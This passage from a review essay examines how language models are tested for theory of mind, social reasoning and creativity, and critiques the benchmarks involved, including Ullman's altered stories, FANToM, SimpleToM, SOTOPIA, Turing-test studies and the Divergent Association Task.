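Kosinski also replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found support for the second point. They changed the story a little at a time, and their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This can't explain a wrong answer to the question about Mark, who only has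 to remember where he put the cat.

A bigger problem for Ullman's argument is that the changes aren't trivial for people either. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave such altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly on them. A model's failure on such a story therefore can't count against it until researchers know how people do on the same story.

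### Five tests and one awkward remark

Most of the study by Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five tests. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", which involve things like lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions, and about 50 people took each test. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public, and GPT-4 did no worse on the new items than on the originals.

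People and models were both almost perfect on false-belief tests. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The correct answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, so it had evidently worked out what Lisa probably believed but hadn't committed to it in its earlier answers.

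Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the faux pas test, but the correct answer to the test's key question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model can get it right by always answering "no". Strachan and colleagues wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and versions that gave no indication either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but Llama 2 answered these two versions much alike. The flaw was acceptable in a test for people because few people would answer "no" regardless of the story.

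Testing several social abilities also guards against reading too much into a model's score on false-belief stories. *ToMBench* (2024) covers many social abilities with multiple-choice tests. A version of GPT-4 scored higher than people on its false-belief stories, but the best overall score for any model was 10.8 percentage points below people's.

### Longer chains of belief, and emotions

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested up to six layers of belief, counting the reader's own thought as the first. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The factual statements show whether a wrong answer comes from misreading a long sentence rather than from misjudging what someone thinks. They collected 29,259 responses from UK adults,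 each of whom judged one statement.

GPT-4 was right on 89% of the statements about mental states, and people were right on 90%. To get the figure for people, Street and colleagues marked the answer that most people gave to each statement, rather than averaging individual scores. A majority can be right even when 45% of people are wrong, so a typical person probably scored below 90%, which makes GPT-4's result more impressive.

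The headline claim that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order is weaker. GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%, a difference of six answers out of 56 that wasn't statistically significant. At the fifth order, people scored 98% and GPT-4 scored 82%, and that difference was significant. The design does avoid the flaw in the faux pas test, because half of the statements are false. LaMDA, an older Google model, therefore scored 50% by answering "true" to everything.

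Models outperform people by a wider margin on tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical item, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other items are about what to do when, for example, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

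The scores for people come from the studies that first validated the tests, and the participants in those studies were mostly students and paid online workers. Experts or psychological theories determined the right answers, so a model that has learned the theories could score well without being any better at comforting a colleague. It may also have seen the items, since the full lists for three of the five tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals. Recall explains this less well, because raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be very similar to an old one.

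### Who knows what in a conversation

In most of these tests, one short story leads to one or two questions. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, instead used group conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss information. In one, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. The questions come in several forms that all depend on knowing that Nathaniel missed this part:

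- what Nathaniel believes about the subject
- which people in the conversation could answer a factual question about it
- which of them have access to a given piece of information

The strictest score counts a set of questions as correct only if every answer is right. Someone who has kept track of who heard what should get them all. A model that relies on the wording of a question will get some right and others wrong, which Kim and colleagues call illusory theory of mind. In 2023 GPT-4 had the best strict score of the models tested, 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for graduate students.

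Newer models do far better. In 2026, on a sample of 174 of the 870 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. They did better when choosing between two possible beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. Opus 4.8, for example, treated Nathaniel as knowing about Ecuador.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret. As with the long Sokoban corridors, one mistake fails a whole set of questions. The comparison is also inexact, because a model graded the 2026 answers, while the students' score comes from the original study. At least one answer in the key is doubtful too. Collin greets Nina as "Elena". The real Elena had heard him describe a family tradition, and according to the key, he believes Nina doesn't know about it. A model answered otherwise because Collin seemed to have confused the two women, and it was marked wrong.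 None of the four models is still among the strongest, so the gap may have narrowed further.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, returned to Ullman's challenge with four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four answered every first-order Sally–Anne story correctly, and only Grok made a mistake on the second-order ones. Because Ullman's stories had been online for years, de Haan and colleagues also wrote new ones with the same kinds of changes.

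The models handled most of the altered stories. Claude was the only model whose reasoning de Haan and colleagues could switch off. On ten questions from five of the altered stories, it scored ten out of ten with reasoning on and seven with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social understanding.

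Two changes still caused nearly all the models to fail. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. Every model predicted that he would look on the chest. Claude treated the story as "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning, although the flower is now in plain view. The other story used transparent containers, and only GPT-5 earned even partial credit. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene.

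The stories may also be at fault. The new version of the first one leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version in which the character looks around the room, so a reader could reasonably think the question is about where Adu expects the flower to be as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the new stories on people, so nobody knows how many would also choose the chest.

### Patterns that only a machine would use

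Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, object that researchers check these tests for problems that affect people but overlook those that affect models. If the right answer usually shares more words with the story than the wrong one, few people will notice, but a model can exploit the pattern. Of the 16 studies they surveyed, fewer than half checked for such patterns, and none of those that did found that models outperformed people on any measure.

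Researchers can build a machine check into a test by adding irrelevant sentences, asking the same thing in several ways, or including stories for which the usual answer is wrong. They can also check a finished test by measuring how many words the answers share with the stories, or by training a small, old model on some of the items and testing it on the rest. A model like BERT, from 2018, is unlikely to understand minds, so if it does very well, the items probably contain a giveaway.

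Soubki and Rambow trained three small models in this way on four tests. On SimpleToM and BigToM, where large models had scored very highly, the small ones averaged between 93% and 100%. On FANToM, they scored 66% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on multiple-choice ones. They scored 61% on Common-ToM, which uses real conversations.

This is good evidence that SimpleToM and BigToM are poor tests of theory of mind, but weaker evidence about how large models pass them. The small models learned from hundreds or thousands of items in the same format, but a large model usually takes the test without that practice, so it has had less chance to learn the test's quirks. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that the two tests might simply be easier.

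The survey's main finding is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Only five studies count as having found that models outscored people, and for SimpleToM this was a guess, since nobody had measured people's scores. ToMBench is not among the five, even though GPT-4 beat people on its false-belief stories. The study by Strachan and colleagues counts as lacking a machine check, yet its rewritten faux pas stories exposed the kind of shortcut that such a check is meant to catch.

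Some tests try to meet the objection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, which automatically searches for varied and difficult stories. GPT-4o scored just above chance on them. Because ExploreToM selects for difficulty, it's better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often a model goes wrong. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models as researchers test animals, with many different experiments that each rule out a simpler explanation, such as learned associations.

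Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying only on its answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They compared false-belief stories with stories about photographs that have gone out of date. If someone photographs the cat in the basket and Mark then moves the cat, the photograph is wrong about where the cat is, but it has no beliefs. Some of the same components tracked the mismatch in both kinds of story, and also in a task with no natural language. This makes it unlikely that the model just memorised Sally–Anne stories, and it means that a right answer about Sally is partly evidence of a more general ability to notice when a representation no longer matches the world. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also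 has mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

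## Social reasoning: the case for testing interaction and consistency

In tests designed for people, a model reads about characters it will never interact with and answers questions about them. Two groups of researchers think correct answers to such questions are too little evidence of social reasoning. The first group holds that social ability shows only in how a system adapts to others. Someone may know, for example, that a colleague will go to the old meeting room and still not think to phone him. The second group holds that having a theory of mind means having a single consistent account of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so correct answers are weak evidence of it unless they all come from that account.

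### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue for the first view in *Position*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well in response. They think most benchmarks are broken because these tests measure only literal theory of mind.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move, such as Rock. A win earns one point, a tie nothing, and a loss costs a point. In each round the model chooses a move and, in answer to a separate prompt, predicts the partner's. The measure of adaptation is regret, the points lost compared with the best possible play:

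regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points earned) ÷ number of rounds

Answering Rock with Paper every time earns 100 points and has a regret of zero. Choosing the three moves equally often earns about zero points, so the regret is about 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7% | 0.54 |
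| Small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 63.7% | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's move almost every time, but its own moves were close to random. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but not against one that has played Rock fifty times in a row.

Better predictions would not have solved the problem. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, the partner's next move, its regret was still 0.24. The learning program had lower regret, even though it had to discover both the rules and the partner's habits. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to reason over a long record of moves, which is more a general weakness than a social one.

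The reasoning model adapted well to partners that never changed, even though its stated predictions were often wrong. It did much worse with partners whose moves depended on its previous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program. It did badly in the prisoner's dilemma too, where each player is tempted to betray the other, but it did better than the program in a third game, which rewards coordination.

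The learning program only records which moves scored well and has no concept of belief or desire, so low regret is not evidence that a player understands that its partner has a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what it achieves. High regret alongside good predictions is more informative, since it shows that a system can predict its partner's moves and still fail to use those predictions. The models that originally failed this way are now old, and the reasoning model had already overcome the failure in the simplest case.

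### Role-play with private goals

A partner that always plays Rock also doesn't behave like a person. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests richer interactions, in which two agents play characters who don't know each other's goals. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. How much the agents know about each other's characters depends on the characters' relationship. Strangers see nothing of each other's profile, while friends see everything except secrets. The agents take turns to speak, gesture or act, for up to 20 turns.

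A rater then scores each agent on seven scales:

- goal completion, believability and new knowledge gained, from 0 to 10
- effect on the relationship and financial benefit, from −5 to 5
- keeping secrets and following social rules, from −10 to 0

The overall score is the average of the seven scores. GPT-4 rated the conversations, and Zhou and colleagues had people rate 200 of them as a check. When models were playing, the two sets of ratings correlated well for goal completion (0.71) but poorly for keeping secrets (0.22).

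On the 20 hardest tasks, people playing with each other scored 6.15 for goal completion, while GPT-4 playing with people scored 4.85. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, so any bargaining pushed the price above its target. One human buyer opened at $400 instead. A question about a story would probably not expose this failure to anticipate the seller's response. The believability scale is less convincing, because GPT-4 scored 9.25 on it, slightly above the real people's score of about 9.1.

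A SOTOPIA score also depends on the partner. In one conversation, GPT-4 tried to find out whether it and Llama 2 had a friend in common, but Llama 2 kept failing to answer, and both failed the task. Even a competent simulated partner may be unlike a person. GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn and people averaged 16.8, so an agent that does well with long-winded partners might do worse with someone who says less.

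Use of SOTOPIA has spread despite these problems. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes it as the most authoritative benchmark of social intelligence. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train agents. This makes later GPT-4 ratings harder to interpret, because the agents may have learned to produce whatever GPT-4 rates highly, so the study also collected human ratings. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many episodes. Agents with a simple memory achieved their goals less fully as the episodes went on, while people's performance stayed steady.

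### Passing for a person

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is the best-known test of interaction. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it with conversations of five and 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*. In their 2025 results, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

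The models passed the Turing test only with an elaborate prompt that the researchers had written. In Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. Working out what will convince a judge is the part of the test that most needs social reasoning, and the researchers had done much of it for the models.

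Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human participants received and had it write its own role prompt. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

This counted as a pass because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which is a lenient standard with so few judges. Segersven and Henttonen subtract wrong answers from right ones and divide by the total, which gives 0.03. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the result is also compatible with judges who are right twice as often as they are wrong. Still, the result is some evidence against Bergen's suggestion, since the model had devised its own persona.

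Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Judges did better when they probed the known limits of language models. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more strictly when testing GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for the human. The studies used different models, judges and procedures, so it is unclear why their results differ.

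Passing the test shows that a model can keep up a convincing persona under questioning. It shows little about whether the model can work out what a particular person believes or needs, because the judge's only role is to doubt the persona.

### Matching behaviour or matching the computation

Games, role-play and the Turing test measure what a system does. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. The weakest claim is that a model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it reaches them by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory, which represents how mental states cause actions and infers an action's likely causes. Most positive findings support only the weakest claim, while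 researchers who alter false-belief stories are usually testing one of the stronger ones.

In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but this wouldn't show that the test is invalid for animals.

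Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation behind theory of mind, since nobody can list every behaviour it makes possible. They also worry that developers train models on published failures, which raises scores without changing the underlying method. They recommend using open models, whose versions researchers can keep fixed.

Hu and colleagues' proposal is difficult to apply because, as they acknowledge, people may understand others' mental states in several ways, and psychologists don't agree on which computation they use. People may apply a theory, imagine what they would do in someone else's place, or read mental states directly from visible cues. Researchers can't check whether a model uses the same method as people until they know what that method is, but they can check for properties that any theory should have.

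### Fruit and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests three such properties. A theory of mind should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, applying equally to different situations. It should also be consistent, so that predicting an action from mental states agrees with inferring mental states from an action.

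The coherence test describes a man called Jason who stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o read 243 versions, each stating what the containers held, what Jason believed they held and which fruit he liked, and predicted which container he would open. Because Jason can't see inside, the real contents shouldn't affect his choice. He should open the box unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds some he likes. GPT-4o's predictions fit this rule better than they fit simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or distance.

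To test whether a system's theory is abstract, Muchovej and colleagues rewrote the fruit problems as problems about films at a festival. One film starts in five minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every fruit problem has an exact film counterpart, so a system with one abstract theory should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

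To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues fed GPT-4o's inferences back to it. Suppose it reads that Jason thinks the box holds only apples and that he walks to the basket, and it infers that he dislikes apples and likes oranges. Given those preferences and his beliefs, it should then predict that he walks to the basket. In both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement the researchers expected. They conclude that its social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind.

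That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An extra 85 minutes' wait is a much greater burden than 50 steps, so even someone with a good theory might choose differently in the two settings. The consistency test avoids this problem by staying within one setting, but it has no human baseline. People also failed many of the altered false-belief stories, so they may not reach near-perfect agreement either.

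The results also come from a single model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024. They expect other models to perform similarly, but that expectation needs testing because some models have since become better at altered stories by reasoning before they answer.

### Knowing what Mary knows

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test consistency with everyday stories and include newer models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

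- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. There are 1,147 stories.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
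| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes this kind of failure as a gap between knowing and doing. Newer reasoning models also fail this way, and GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview on both of the harder questions. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

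However, the main character is always unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", as in the original faux pas test, and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that leans towards negative answers would therefore do well on the first question and badly on the third, regardless of what it understood. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips is a bad choice given the facts but a sensible one given what Mary knows. Scores far below 50% suggest that models often judged the action by the facts.

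The behaviour question has neither problem, so it is better evidence of a gap. In one story, Emily hides a venomous snake in a toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even when GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although he couldn't know about the snake.

Models often did better when reminded of their own answer to the awareness question. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The model could evidently use what it knew about Mary, but often didn't without the reminder. This matters for a model working as an agent, because nobody will be there to remind it what a customer doesn't know.

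### Asking for the beliefs themselves

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write out what every character believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet also state that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

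OmniToM uses 895 stories from ToMBench. In the first stage, a model lists the facts of the story and each character's beliefs, and another model compares the list with a reference list. The score, called F₁, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's statements that match the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference that the model found:

F₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

In the second stage, the model labels beliefs from the reference list, for example by whether they are true and whether other characters share them.

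Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-stage score, 61.6%, and the best score on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories, 80.7%. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of the nine models on the ordinary questions. This could mean that right answers don't reliably show how well a model tracks beliefs, or that writing a complete list is a separate skill.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists. When Bawatneh and colleagues compared its lists with human ones for 21 stories, its lists scored only 72.9%, so a score of 61.6% may be closer to a realistic maximum than it looks. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points, though the rankings changed little.

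Models identified the facts of a story more reliably than its characters' beliefs. In the second stage, they had particular trouble labelling beliefs as private, shared or public, with accuracy between 56% and 75%. GPT-5 scored 67% on this task, compared with 83% on labelling beliefs as true, false or unknown.

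## Creativity: the case for scores computed from the text

There is no single correct wedding toast to grade others against, but psychologists broadly agree that a creative product must be both novel and appropriate. It must differ from what people usually produce and still suit its purpose. A toast copied from a website is not novel, and a string of random words would not work as a toast.

Some researchers think a program can score enough of creativity from the text alone. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CreativityPrism* that human grading is too slow and expensive for a field in which new models appear nearly every week. A formula costs almost nothing to apply and always gives the same text the same score, so researchers can compare dozens of models with thousands of people.

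### Uses for a brick

Psychologists have mostly tested creativity through divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, give the example of a brick. Building a house with it is a typical answer, and using it as a paperweight is more creative.

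The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking include broader questions, such as what would happen if people suddenly lost the ability to sleep. They traditionally give four scores:

- fluency, the number of usable ideas
- flexibility, the number of different kinds of idea
- originality, how uncommon the ideas are
- elaboration, how much detail they contain

Someone who suggests using a brick as a paperweight, a doorstop and a bookend has offered three ideas but shown little flexibility, because all three uses depend on the brick's weight. The current verbal test does not score elaboration.

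Fluency, the number of ideas produced, is a poor measure of creativity in a model that will list 200 uses for an object on request. Originality has usually required human raters, and automatic scores correlate only moderately with theirs (0.46 to 0.66 in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*).

### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, needs no raters. It works like this:

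1. The test-taker writes ten English nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Names and technical terms don't count.
2. A program keeps the first seven valid words, so a few misspellings do no harm.
3. It looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning. The usual embeddings, called GloVe, come from counts of which words appear near each other in a huge collection of text.
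4. It calculates the distance between the two words in each of the 21 possible pairs.
5. The average of the 21 distances is the score.

The distance depends on cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for words that appear in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

For example, a list might have just three words, "cat", "dog" and "volcano", with invented similarities of 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and volcano, and 0.15 for dog and volcano. The distances are 20, 90 and 85, and the score is their average, 65. Replacing "dog" with "justice" might change the distances to 95, 90 and 85, for a score of 90. A full list of seven words has 21 pairs, so one closely related pair lowers the score less. If its distance is 20 instead of 90, the score falls by 70 ÷ 21, or about 3.3 points. Most scores are between 50 and 100.

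### Models against 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex. The researchers asked each model for ten words that differed from one another, and repeated this 500 times, each in a new conversation. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and GeminiPro scored about the same as people. Every model scored much lower when the researchers left out the instruction to make the words different, so the models were responding to that instruction.

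No model released up to June 2025 matched the average of the top half of people, and the top 10% were further ahead. Part of this gap arises because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top half by scores on this same test, so its average excludes the low-scoring lists, while a model's average includes its worst valid ones.

Newer models have probably closed much of the gap. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues measured an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4 in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026). The 26,585 people in the study by Zhuo and colleagues averaged 80.9, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If their scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages about 86, and 91.7 is higher than roughly 95% of the scores. The comparison is rough because Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words.

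Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with about 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and models' only from 70 to 85. Shen says models should match people on average because they learn from human data, but GPT-5.4's score counts against this.

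Researchers can also change a model's score by adjusting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4's average rose with temperature, reaching 85.6 at the highest setting, above 72% of people. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) had found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when its word choice had no randomness, and that a higher temperature raised other models' scores but not GPT-4's. A model's rank among people therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

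### Random words and a cue

A program with no creativity can also do well on the DAT. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them alongside lists from leading models. They used a newer kind of embedding because GloVe can overrate rare words. No model family beat the random nouns at any temperature. Most models scored higher when told to maximise their DAT score than when given the usual instructions.

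Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words using the embedding distances themselves. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models. People find the task hard because one word brings related words to mind, but a program that draws words at random makes no such associations.

These results also suggest that the DAT has a practical ceiling. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models and found that scores rose with model size but levelled off among the largest. Creativity itself may level off, or the largest models may be near that ceiling. They found the same pattern when models wrote plot summaries of real films, but a model that knew a film could summarise it without inventing anything.

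Nakajima and colleagues responded to the problem of random words with the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT). The ten words must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The program calculates novelty as in the DAT and adds a score for relevance to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + average cosine similarity to the cue)

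A model passes if its words are clearly closer to the cues than random nouns are. Its final score is then its novelty alone.

Every model passed, and the ranking changed. Smaller, faster models generally scored highest, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and safety makes large models more predictable, though they didn't test this. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation, because a model that barely passes isn't penalized for straying from the cue, and straying makes it easier to find words that differ from each other. The small models with the highest novelty also had the lowest appropriateness. Nakajima and colleagues' plot of both scores is more informative than the ranking, and no model family was best on both.

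### Which word tests predict creative work

The DAT could still be useful if models that score well on it also do better creative work. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found some support for this in haikus, film synopses and very short stories, where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, as it had on the DAT. But they scored the writing mainly by the semantic distances between its words, which is also how the DAT is scored. Two tests that share a scoring method may give similar results because of that method, as Desai and colleagues found for benchmarks in general.

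Schapiro and colleagues ran a better check by giving word tests to 55 models and comparing the results with scores on seven existing benchmarks of creative work. They used the DAT, the CDAT, the Remote Associates Test and PACE. In the Remote Associates Test, a model finds the word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". In PACE, it writes chains of associations, and a program measures how far each chain moves in meaning.

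More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so Schapiro and colleagues also calculated each correlation after removing what general ability would predict. Their measure of general ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the range of correlations across three writing benchmarks and two benchmarks of output diversity (how much a model's answers to the same request differ).

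| Test | Creative writing | Creative writing, adjusted for general ability | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.68 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| CDAT | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 0.25 on both |
| PACE | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.52 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Remote Associates | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.28 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

After the adjustment, only the DAT still predicted all three writing benchmarks to a statistically significant degree. This weakens the objection about random words. A program can score well on the DAT without being creative, but among language models, higher scores go with better writing. The CDAT has a better rationale, but it predicted none of the three benchmarks.

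However, the DAT may partly predict which writing language models grade highly. Its unadjusted correlation was 0.49 on the benchmark where people vote for the writing they prefer, and higher on the two where language models grade the writing. The benchmarks covered different sets of models, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

The evidence that these tests predict creative work in people is also modest. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between the DAT and the Alternative Uses Task, which correlates at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report.

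None of the tests significantly predicted output diversity. With only 25 and 27 models on those two benchmarks, a correlation had to be nearly 0.4 to count as significant, so a weaker correlation remains possible.

### The same good answer every time

The DAT can't detect repetition between lists because it measures only the distances within each one. A model that wrote the same high-scoring list 500 times would still have a high average. In practice, GPT-5.4, the top scorer in the tests by Schapiro and colleagues, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40, even at a very high temperature. Someone who needs one wedding toast may not mind such repetition, but people who hear toasts from several users of the same model will notice it.

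Researchers measure diversity across outputs by giving a model the same request many times and comparing the answers. The Hivemind benchmark averages the distance between every pair of whole answers, much as the DAT does with words. More capable models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.59 between Hivemind and MMLU-Pro scores. NoveltyBench uses requests such as naming an African capital or telling a riddle. It penalises answers that are effectively the same as earlier ones, even if the wording differs, and also accounts for quality.

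Counting distinct words is simpler. In random samples of 1,000 words from the lists that Wang, Shen and colleagues collected, people used 577 different words and models used 181. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models, because many people each answered once, while a few models each answered hundreds of times with no memory of their earlier lists. One person in that position might also repeat favourite words.

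Comparing models with their own earlier versions avoids this problem. Schapiro and colleagues tested five base models, which are trained only to continue text, and versions of the same models that were then trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised the average DAT score slightly, from 77.4 to 81.4, but it also made the lists far more alike, with the number of different words across 40 lists falling from 296 to 97.

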